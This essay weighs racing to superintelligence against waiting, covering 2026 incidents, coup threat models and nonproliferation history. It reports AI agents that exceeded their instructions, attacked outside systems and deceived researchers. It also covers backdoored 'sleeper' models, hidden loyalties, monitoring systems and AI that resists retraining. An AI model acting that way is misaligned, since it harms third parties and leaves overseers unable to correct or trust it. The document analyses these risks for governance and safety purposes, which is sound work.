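Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which don't build frontier models, learned a great deal in six days at OpenAI's offices. This weakens the argument that a safety-minded organisation has to build the most advanced AI to study it, although somebody still has to build the model and give outside investigators access.

The investigators had limited access. OpenAI defined the period under investigation, which in practice was July 7 to 13, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them. METR admits that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the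 models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to find out why such incidents happen.

The investigation is also an example of AI helping with safety research. Three people couldn't have read more than a thousand extremely long records in a few days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. METR describes these agents as "often-unreliable", so the investigators couldn't simply trust the agents' findings.

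No general measure of how much AI speeds up safety research seems to exist. A developer can use test scores to show that a model has become more capable, but part of what successful safety work achieves is the absence of accidents, which is harder to measure. The evidence on capability research is much better. It includes the growth in Anthropic's code output and the faster progress in OpenAI's pretraining. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework, that rating meant a model helped each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Nobody yet knows which row of the table above is closest to the truth, so a plan that depends on automated safety research keeping pace is a gamble.

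### Anthropic's incidents

Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

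Human error in the setup only partly explains the models' behavior, according to Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, which gave them some excuse for acting as if they were, but Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

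These cases are less alarming than OpenAI's because no large group of agents worked together against its developer's controls. They are still evidence against the idea that a careful company can stay at the frontier safely. Anthropic has made safety central to its identity since 2021, but its models also attacked strangers' computers because of a mistake in a test.

### The shelved model

The best evidence that a leading company can stop in time is OpenAI's announcement on September 28 that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed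 apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

In Carlsmith's terms, OpenAI found that a model was outside its safety range and held it back before any customer could use it. The company gave up a product it had planned to launch in October, while its competitors kept selling theirs. This is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns.

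OpenAI had already identified persistence as one of the problems after the Hugging Face attack and had been working on it since. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, seemed to show that the work was succeeding. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But the problem returned within weeks in a model meant to be a further improvement, so a fix that works on one model may not last through the next round of training.

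Holding back a release also addresses only part of the danger. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release and did its damage during tests inside OpenAI. A failed model that is kept from customers can still endanger its developer, especially if the developer uses it for research. OpenAI had taken the more relevant step a week earlier, when it paused training of its most advanced models. It did so after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission, and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

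OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem. Seven weeks is probably long enough to improve the later stages of a model's training, and OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But OpenAI both set the standard and decided that the new model had met it. A few weeks of use can't rule out another failure that its tests don't cover, and if the new model does fail, it can do more damage than the experimental one from July.

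### Correcting itself or falling behind

Companies found these problems, disclosed them and changed how they worked, at some disadvantage to themselves. They also got faster at responding. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first signs in late May to understand what its agents were doing. Its new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff are then expected to stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

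That is a large improvement for misbehaviour that the monitors can recognise. For anything new, people still have to notice that something is wrong and work out why. If AI progress became ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during another eight-week delay as it would in about a year and a half at the old pace. Newer models are also becoming harder to oversee, even when they behave better on average.

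All of these corrections came after mistakes that did little damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm as badly aligned as the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if that guess is wrong, learning from failures works only while they are small enough to recover from, and the next one becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

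So the companies are correcting themselves, but so far they have mostly done it after an accident. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is a hopeful exception. It is weaker evidence about a race between states, because the heads of OpenAI's main rivals were also calling for a slowdown at the time, and the delay lasted only weeks. A government that believed a rival was about to gain decisive power would find it much harder to wait.

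A secret national project would also lose some of the outside scrutiny that helped in 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. If agents escaped from a classified laboratory, their victims might not know whom to warn, and the government might have strong reasons not to tell them.

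## Who could be trusted with decisive capability?

If a developer wins the race and keeps control of its superintelligence, everyone else depends on whoever gives the system its orders. Supporters of racing assume this will be a trusted actor, but they mostly argue that their candidate is better than the Chinese Communist Party, which is a low standard for someone who might be able to dominate the world.

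### What a trusted actor would have to show

Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022, drafted in 2017) is roughly a checklist of MIRI's conditions for a winning project, such as tight security and trustworthy command, along with the project's resources and its ability to keep its research from spreading. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make that less dangerous.

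Both are mainly about accidents. A project could do well on nearly everything in them and still put an obedient superintelligence in the hands of a tyrant. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the concentration of power deserves serious attention, but she leaves it aside, except to recommend a plan for an attempted coup within the project. With that gap filled, an actor would have to pass at least five tests:

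- It is competent, and secure enough that nobody can steal its models or tamper with them.
- People inside it can stop the work when they think it has become dangerous.
- It answers to outsiders who can find out what it is doing and overrule it.
- It can bind its own future conduct, so that promises it makes before winning still hold afterwards.
- The people it would have power over accept its having that power.

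Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of staff could halt a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. A senior colleague would carry out the order, and would not interact with the model while on duty so that it couldn't persuade them not to. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and a board would have the final say. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each major step, such as training a larger model or using it inside the project. She doubts that anyone can yet prove a much more advanced model safe, so she expects the project to have to pause.

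She wants Congress to give this board legal authority, which the scientists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb lacked. A panel of four physicists advised the committee that advised the president, and many of their Manhattan Project colleagues disagreed with the panel's support for using the bomb on Japan. The AGI board would have a binding vote, but only on technical safety. Others would decide how the government used its AI. This keeps the board from becoming too powerful, but it also means that the people best able to say no would have no vote on the most dangerous uses of an obedient system.

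### How a winner could turn on its own society

Anyone who wants to seize power in a democracy today needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could make such helpers unnecessary. They describe three ways this could happen:

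- A leader openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader alone.
- Someone who builds the AI gives it a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. They use it to gather power until nobody can stop them.

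Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 0.6%. If obedient AI takes over 90 of the posts, the chance rises to about 60%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so the true figures would be less extreme. But a country could still lose most of the protection that human officers provide, even if the remaining officers were as principled as before.

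Secret loyalties are more speculative, though some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour is hard to remove. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that they had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was much cruder than a lasting loyalty to a person. The researchers also knew the trigger because they had planted it, whereas an auditor looking for a real secret loyalty wouldn't know what would set it off.

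A head of government is best placed to replace soldiers with AI systems, and a developer to plant a hidden loyalty in those systems. Aschenbrenner's national project would combine both opportunities, and would probably also give its leaders exclusive access to the AI it built.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the best systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of having planted a secret loyalty. If an army buys all its AI from one of them, there is a 10% chance that all of it is disloyal. If it divides its purchases equally, there is a 27% chance that some of its AI is disloyal but only a 0.1% chance that all of it is. Dividing the purchases is therefore much safer, unless control of a third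 of the army's AI is enough for a coup.

A country could also keep people in the posts that matter most. But a government that is racing will be reluctant to do this if it thinks its rival's automated army will be larger and react faster.

### The United States government

Aschenbrenner trusts the US government because its institutions have lasted. In Situational Awareness, he points out that the US military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country. Courts, laws, checks and balances, and norms such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders together prevent this. Nobody proposes to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own. He thinks it would be far more radical than government control to let chief executives command superintelligence and hope they turn out to be benevolent dictators.

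This is a good argument about the government as it is now, but a general's refusal can stop an illegal order only if the order can't be carried out without generals. Aschenbrenner sees this problem when he discusses companies. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and a footnote adds that the company's employees wouldn't have to cooperate, because AI would already be doing most of their jobs. By the same reasoning, a president with superintelligence wouldn't need much cooperation from officers or civil servants. The institutions Aschenbrenner trusts have held up while presidents needed that cooperation, and his project would remove most of that need.

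Congress could still refuse to fund the project, and courts could rule against the president. But both depend on other people to carry out their decisions, and Congress can't oversee a project it doesn't know about. Aschenbrenner accepts this and doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

The security he demands would also make oversight harder, because researchers under constant monitoring can't easily warn anyone outside. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a protected channel for dissent. A representative would argue the case so that the objector could stay anonymous, and a panel outside the objector's chain of command would decide it. She bases this on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power. She admits that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using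 such channels.

Her proposed board has a similar weakness, because a seat created by Congress may offer little protection against a president, the person the board would most need to resist. One of her models for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of them midway through the commissioner's term. She also says that a coup within the project might require the military to intervene, but this assumes that the plotters don't already control the military or the AI it relies on.

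The US government also has trouble binding its successors. It helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and abandoned it in 2018, after a change of president. A later president could also abandon a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence. The roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States have even less reason than Americans to accept its rule.

### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

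Aschenbrenner dismisses AI companies' special arrangements for governing themselves, saying they "collapsed the first time they were tested". The best-known test came at OpenAI, where a nonprofit board controlled the company and had the legal power to remove its chief executive. On November 17, 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but little other power. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

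The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 was an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project. A law firm that reviewed the events found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the episode shows that staff and investors can keep a board from removing a chief executive they support. The board also knew less than it needed to. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

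The employees' threat to leave worked because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. The same threat could also have stopped a reckless chief executive. As AI takes over the company's research, that check weakens, and a future chief executive might not need the staff's support at all.

OpenAI's later restructuring is slightly more encouraging. In December 2024, the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The arrangement completed that October removed the cap on investors' profits, but the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. So officials with legal power over OpenAI did make it change course, though they would find it much harder to judge whether a new model was safe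 or had a secret loyalty.

Anthropic has tried to solve the problem with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can eventually choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the rules without the trustees' consent. The trust might therefore restrain Anthropic's managers, but not its shareholders if enough of them agreed. It could also face the same pressure from staff and investors that defeated OpenAI's board.

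Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the more general objection that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested to control political power. By default, a company's chief executive or its board and shareholders would control its AGI. A chief executive with superintelligence might outwit the board, make a deal with the largest shareholders, or ignore both. Even if corporate governance worked as intended, a small group of shareholders would have the final say over the rest of the world.

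Forethought nevertheless considers a company less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. If so, a company's trustworthiness matters most before the state steps in. A government that steps in late would also have little time to design safeguards for its project or bring in allies.

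### What the Pentagon and Anthropic feared from each other

In 2026 the US government and a leading AI company argued in court over which of them could be trusted. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and in February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk".

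The government had used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products didn't pose a meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

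Each side had a reasonable argument. An elected government can't let a supplier decide which missions its armed forces may carry out, and Anthropic's executives answer to no voters. But "all lawful purposes" is reassuring only if the law is adequate and the government interprets it honestly. Existing law barely covers AI that could monitor an entire population, because such monitoring wasn't possible when legislators wrote the law.

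Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority in Washington held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. This is close to the fear of secret loyalties, except that the Pentagon worried about AI that secretly refuses to act. It was enough that the Pentagon had grounds for concern and could not simply take the company's word, so the court didn't have to find that Anthropic had done this.

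The ruling also shows how hard it would be to replace with AI the generals who refuse illegal orders. An AI that refused to help overthrow the constitution would do what Aschenbrenner relies on those generals to do. But the Pentagon sees an AI that might refuse orders as a security risk, particularly if a private company decides what it refuses. Congress could settle this by writing the limits into law and having independent experts check that military AI follows them. The armed forces would then know in advance what their systems would refuse, and the company wouldn't decide it.

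Anthropic's refusal was costly, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than a published principle. It was less effective as a check on the state. Within a day of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement included similar limits. If OpenAI had been willing to accept fewer limits, Anthropic could not have prevented it.

### A coalition of democracies

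If neither one government nor one company is trustworthy enough, several governments might monitor one another. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want democracies to work together, which Amodei calls an entente, but neither explains how allies would restrain the US government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to explain this and includes a draft treaty.

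The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The AGI project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could buy shares. All members would give up training frontier models outside the project. Countries that didn't join but stopped their own frontier training would get some of the profits, cheap access to AI and a promise to respect their sovereignty.

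The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone and block any it opposed. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block a major decision.

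A government could ignore the votes, so the plan adds physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut them down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

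These safeguards would restrain Washington more than Aschenbrenner's general appeal to checks and balances, but they would still leave it opportunities to take over. The project has to unlock a model to use it, and half of the computers running it would be on American soil. The American government could try to disable the switches first. The allies would have to notice and react quickly, perhaps against a government that already had a superintelligence's help.

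Forethought prefers a coalition mainly because each member would fear losing power to the others and would insist on safeguards. It is also much less likely that most of the leaders will want to be dictators than that one of them will. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.1%. The 10% figure is invented, and the leaders' ambitions wouldn't really be independent, since similar political movements often rise in several countries at once. The American president's intentions also matter more in this plan than those of New Zealand's prime minister.

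The coalition has less of a claim to govern everyone else. Forethought admits that the list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population and defends it as the most that might be politically feasible. *AGI and World Government* adds two arguments for leaving power with the democracies:

- Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude. Going from a few hundred million to eight billion adds only about one more.
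- In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries likeliest to join the project, only 31% did.

The argument from orders of magnitude shows that a coalition would be far better than a dictator, but it is unlikely to satisfy the billions of people who make up the last order of magnitude. The survey is also weak support for excluding them, because many people who tell a pollster they would like a strong leader would presumably still object to one from another country. Olle Häggström's demand for the consent of most of humanity would rule out this coalition and every other candidate.

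A coalition could fail in more ordinary ways too. Nine governments would make decisions more slowly than one, and each additional member would give spies another way in. Forethought tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option.

### One project or several

A coalition would still put all of the frontier work in one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether that is wise, and finds that most of the arguments point both ways:

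| | For one project | For several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Companies no longer compete to be first | Regulation could limit the racing, and companies also compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooling chips could give a longer lead, and more time to pause | China might pool its chips too, and officials who had promised to win might find it harder to pause |
| Theft | There are fewer systems to protect, and the government can help | A single project is a bigger prize and may attract earlier and stronger attacks |
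| Abuse of power | Rules could limit what the project does, and companies could sell services based on its models | Rivals can expose wrongdoing, and compete to give the public access to good AI |

Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, because it would increase the risk of concentrated power. With several companies, more people outside each one would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty in its models. The companies would also have to sell their best models to compete, making it harder for a small group to keep the most powerful AI to itself. A single project could promise to allow audits and share its models, but its leaders could break that promise without losing customers to a rival. Forethought also points out that the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will be tied to the government, since the president will have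 fewer to deal with.

Forethought holds this view with great uncertainty and formed it before the events of 2026. Those events give the view some support, since another company, Hugging Face, first reported the attack by OpenAI's agents. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that several companies may check one another better than they check a government, which can switch to a more compliant supplier.

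Each additional project also adds an organisation that might lose control of its AI. Barnett and Scher of MIRI rated the risk of losing control as high whether companies went on competing or the government took over. People who mainly fear loss of control will want few projects, preferably slow ones, while those who mainly fear a coup will want several.

Companies can check one another only while their AI is roughly equal, but the racing strategy requires a winner far ahead of everyone else. Once one project can overpower armies, a competitor a year behind is no more able to restrain it than anyone else is. A government could let several companies compete at first and merge them later, as Aschenbrenner expects, but the merger would remove this check just when the AI became powerful enough to make a coup possible.

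### Whether trust can come before the power

Nobody has had decisive capability, so the candidates can be judged only by how they behave without it. While others can still punish it, a dishonest actor waiting for its chance will follow the rules just as an honest one would. Choices that require a sacrifice are more informative. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work to keep its limits on Claude, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Even these choices are weak evidence of what either company would do with the power to ignore its government, or of who would be running it by then.

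Promises have the same weakness. Forethought asks what, concretely, would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power", and says it has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough. A safeguard that works only if the winner chooses to honour it adds no protection, so other people have to be able to enforce the safeguards by shutting down the computers or withholding part of the weights.

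However, a superintelligence that could disable a nuclear arsenal might well be able to get around a switch. The most important safeguard may therefore be the AI itself. Developers could train it to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, and could publish the rules they had trained it to follow. But the owner could still retrain it. If the AI resisted retraining, it would protect people from a bad owner, but humans would also have lost control of it. One way to address both problems is to build an AI that may refuse a task but never resists retraining, and to require several independent parties to approve any change to its goals. Forethought's treaty similarly requires two-thirds of the founders to agree on the AI's goals.

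All this would reduce the winner's advantage. An actor that gives others real means of stopping it no longer dominates them completely, and may need their agreement before acting against a rival's project. Some supporters of racing will find that too slow in an emergency. But the less power an actor gives up, the more everyone else has to trust its character. Hastings-Woodhouse advises the American project to plan from the start how it would use a decisive advantage without using violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. If this proves impossible, as she thinks it may, she advises the project to turn to diplomacy.

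Allies and legislators will have the most influence before anyone has superintelligence. For example, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips is Dutch, so the Netherlands could demand a share of control in return for supplying those machines. Anyone who already had an overwhelming lead would have much less reason to agree.

Governments may not feel any urgency until then, so Forethought has also proposed a convention that would begin once AI reached certain levels of capability. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on how to govern what comes next. Negotiators took nine years to agree on the Law of the Sea, so countries would need to have most of the text ready before a one-month pause began.

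## Would victory bring a stable end to the danger?

Supporters of racing expect the danger to end if a trustworthy actor builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and becomes strong enough to stop everyone else. But other people would still know how to build such a system, and many would still want one.

### What the winner would still have to do

The winner would have at least four jobs:

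- Stop rival projects, including secret ones, for as long as anyone could build a dangerous system.
- Defend people against the weapons that superintelligence helps to invent.
- Keep its own AI safe through every upgrade.
- Hand over power peacefully to successors who are as trustworthy as it was.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that technology has steadily lowered the cost of destruction, and he expects this to continue after superintelligence. He imagines mosquito-sized drones carrying poison, and germs that spread silently, kill on command and are cheap enough for terrorists. He cites an American assessment that North Korea has a national biological weapons programme but limited ability to genetically engineer organisms, a limit that AI might remove. He also expects new weapons and defences to upset deterrence repeatedly.

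Some of these jobs conflict. A winner that keeps improving its AI could lose control of any new version. If each major upgrade carried a 1% risk, the chance of losing control over ten upgrades would be nearly 10%. A winner that stopped upgrading would avoid this risk, but a secret project could then catch up by reaching a fixed level. The winner would therefore have to police the world more strictly.

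Handing over power is risky too. If an American government won the race, control of its advantage would be at stake in about a dozen presidential elections over the next 50 years. If each election had a 2% chance of putting someone in office who would abuse the advantage, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 22%. The 2% is invented, but even a small risk at each election adds up, so it isn't enough to trust the government that wins the race.

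### When some danger remains

The simplest survival calculation, in which racing came out slightly ahead, assumed that the danger disappears after the transition to superintelligence.

The next table uses the same invented numbers (5 years at a 1% yearly risk and a 15% transition risk for racing, 20 years at a 1% yearly risk and a 5% transition risk for waiting). It adds a yearly risk after the transition and covers 50 years from today for both paths.

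| Yearly risk after the transition | Race | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| 0.1% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.5% | 64.5% | 66.9% |
| 1% | 51.4% | 57.5% |

If the remaining risk is 0.5% a year, waiting becomes the safer choice. Racing replaces 15 years of exposure at 1% a year with 15 years at the lower remaining risk. With these numbers, that benefit no longer makes up for a more dangerous transition once the remaining risk exceeds about 0.26% a year. Looking further ahead than 50 years doesn't change which path is better, because both face the same yearly risk from year 20 onwards.

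A supporter of racing can reply that the two paths would leave different levels of risk. If the winner could cut the annual risk to 0.1% while a world that waited was left with 0.5%, racing would be much safer, at 77.3% against 66.9%. If those risks were reversed, waiting would be safer, at 75.4% against 64.5%. In this example, the kind of world each path leads to therefore matters more than how soon it gets there.

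Even a small annual risk adds up to a large one if it never falls. At 0.5% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops to half after about 138 years, and at 0.1% a year, after about 700. But if the risk started at 0.5% a year and halved every decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be about 93%. The winner of the race would therefore need to keep lowering the risk, because holding it at a low level would only postpone a catastrophe.

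### Four years of atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This monopoly is the closest historical parallel to winning the race to superintelligence, and the United States tried to use it to put nuclear technology under international control.

In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work. Its members wanted the authority to do advanced research itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they thought inspectors who only policed other people's work would not know enough to recognise new threats. This would be an even greater problem for anyone inspecting AI.

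Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added specific penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape them. Acheson and Lilienthal's report had deliberately avoided both subjects, as Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* explains. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted a ban on the bomb first. It abstained when the plan came to a vote on December 31, 1946, and the plan was dead by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*. Both countries continued their bomb programmes.

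*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined". The two countries had conflicting interests around the world and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By mid-1946, the American government had given up whatever hope it had in international control. Although it was official policy, some Americans supported it only tentatively or cynically. A winner in AI might make a similar offer without expecting a rival to accept it.

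The monopoly didn't give the United States much control over Soviet behaviour either. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while only the Americans had the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was spying for the Soviet Union, and his information was a key factor in Soviet progress, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. Less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

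Some people wanted to preserve the American nuclear monopoly by force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested in the late 1940s that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. In August 1950, when the Americans still had far more atomic bombs than the Soviets, the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly argued that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The State Department disowned his speech.

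Mateusz notes that the United States didn't attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to stop a rival from catching up. He takes this as significant evidence that it wouldn't attack China over AI. If so, a country could win the race and then be unwilling to launch the attack that would make winning useful.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the owner of a superintelligence would also hold back. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and could not have counted on a quick victory. The owner of a superintelligence might be able to disable a rival's data centres without killing anyone, and a president who would never order a nuclear attack might order that. Governments sometimes do use force to stop a weapons programme, at least when the target has no nuclear weapons of its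 own, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

### The treaty that came later

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they were offered help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on this precedent, and he adds that American military power ultimately backs the treaty.

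The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an odd precedent for winning a race, however. By 1968, five countries had the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union, which could each destroy the other, drafted the treaty together to keep other countries from getting it. The United States had tried to control the technology through the Baruch Plan while it still had a monopoly, but the plan failed. The treaty is closer to what Hendrycks and his colleagues hope will grow out of mutual sabotage than to a settlement imposed by a winner.

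The treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and the high cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also needed repeated strengthening. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then negotiated stronger powers for inspectors, which many countries accepted. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

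The conference that reviews the treaty failed again in May 2026. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that it deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over a single regional issue. Khotcholava (2026) found six months later that governments were still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The treaty is still in force, which suggests that a regime can last a long time without its members agreeing on much.

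Countries that gave up weapons have less reason to be satisfied. Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s, after the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO's bombing helped rebels overthrow its ruler. Chinese leaders would presumably remember both cases if Washington asked them to give up superintelligence in return for a guarantee of noninterference.

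### Where AI differs

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the nuclear case is a single example and that AI differs from it in several ways. The most important difference for a lasting settlement is that more nuclear weapons add little security once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this for AI, where one more advance might let a competitor overtake everyone else.

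Enforcement would also be harder to keep up than it is for nuclear weapons. Making material for a nuclear bomb still takes industrial plants that are hard to hide, while dangerous AI projects would get smaller as algorithms improved. The AI that policed those projects could itself get out of control.

In some ways, the winner of a race to superintelligence would be better placed than the United States was in the 1940s. American intelligence knew little about the Soviet bomb project, whereas a superintelligence could search far more information for signs of a secret programme and might find ways to stop one without a war. Today's great powers also know more about each other than those of 1946 did, and their economic systems are more compatible. The failure of the Baruch Plan therefore doesn't show that a much stronger winner would fail too, although others would have more to fear from a winner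 with that much power.

### Four possible endpoints

People who expect the danger to end have different worlds in mind.

| Endpoint | What would keep it going | Does it last without constant enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated nonproliferation | Inspections, shared benefits and the threat of force | No, and inspections would have to become stricter as algorithms improve |
| Lasting military superiority | The winner staying ahead | No, the winner would have to keep improving its AI and watching its rivals |
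| One world authority | The absence of any outside rival | Only partly, since it would still have to find secret projects at home |
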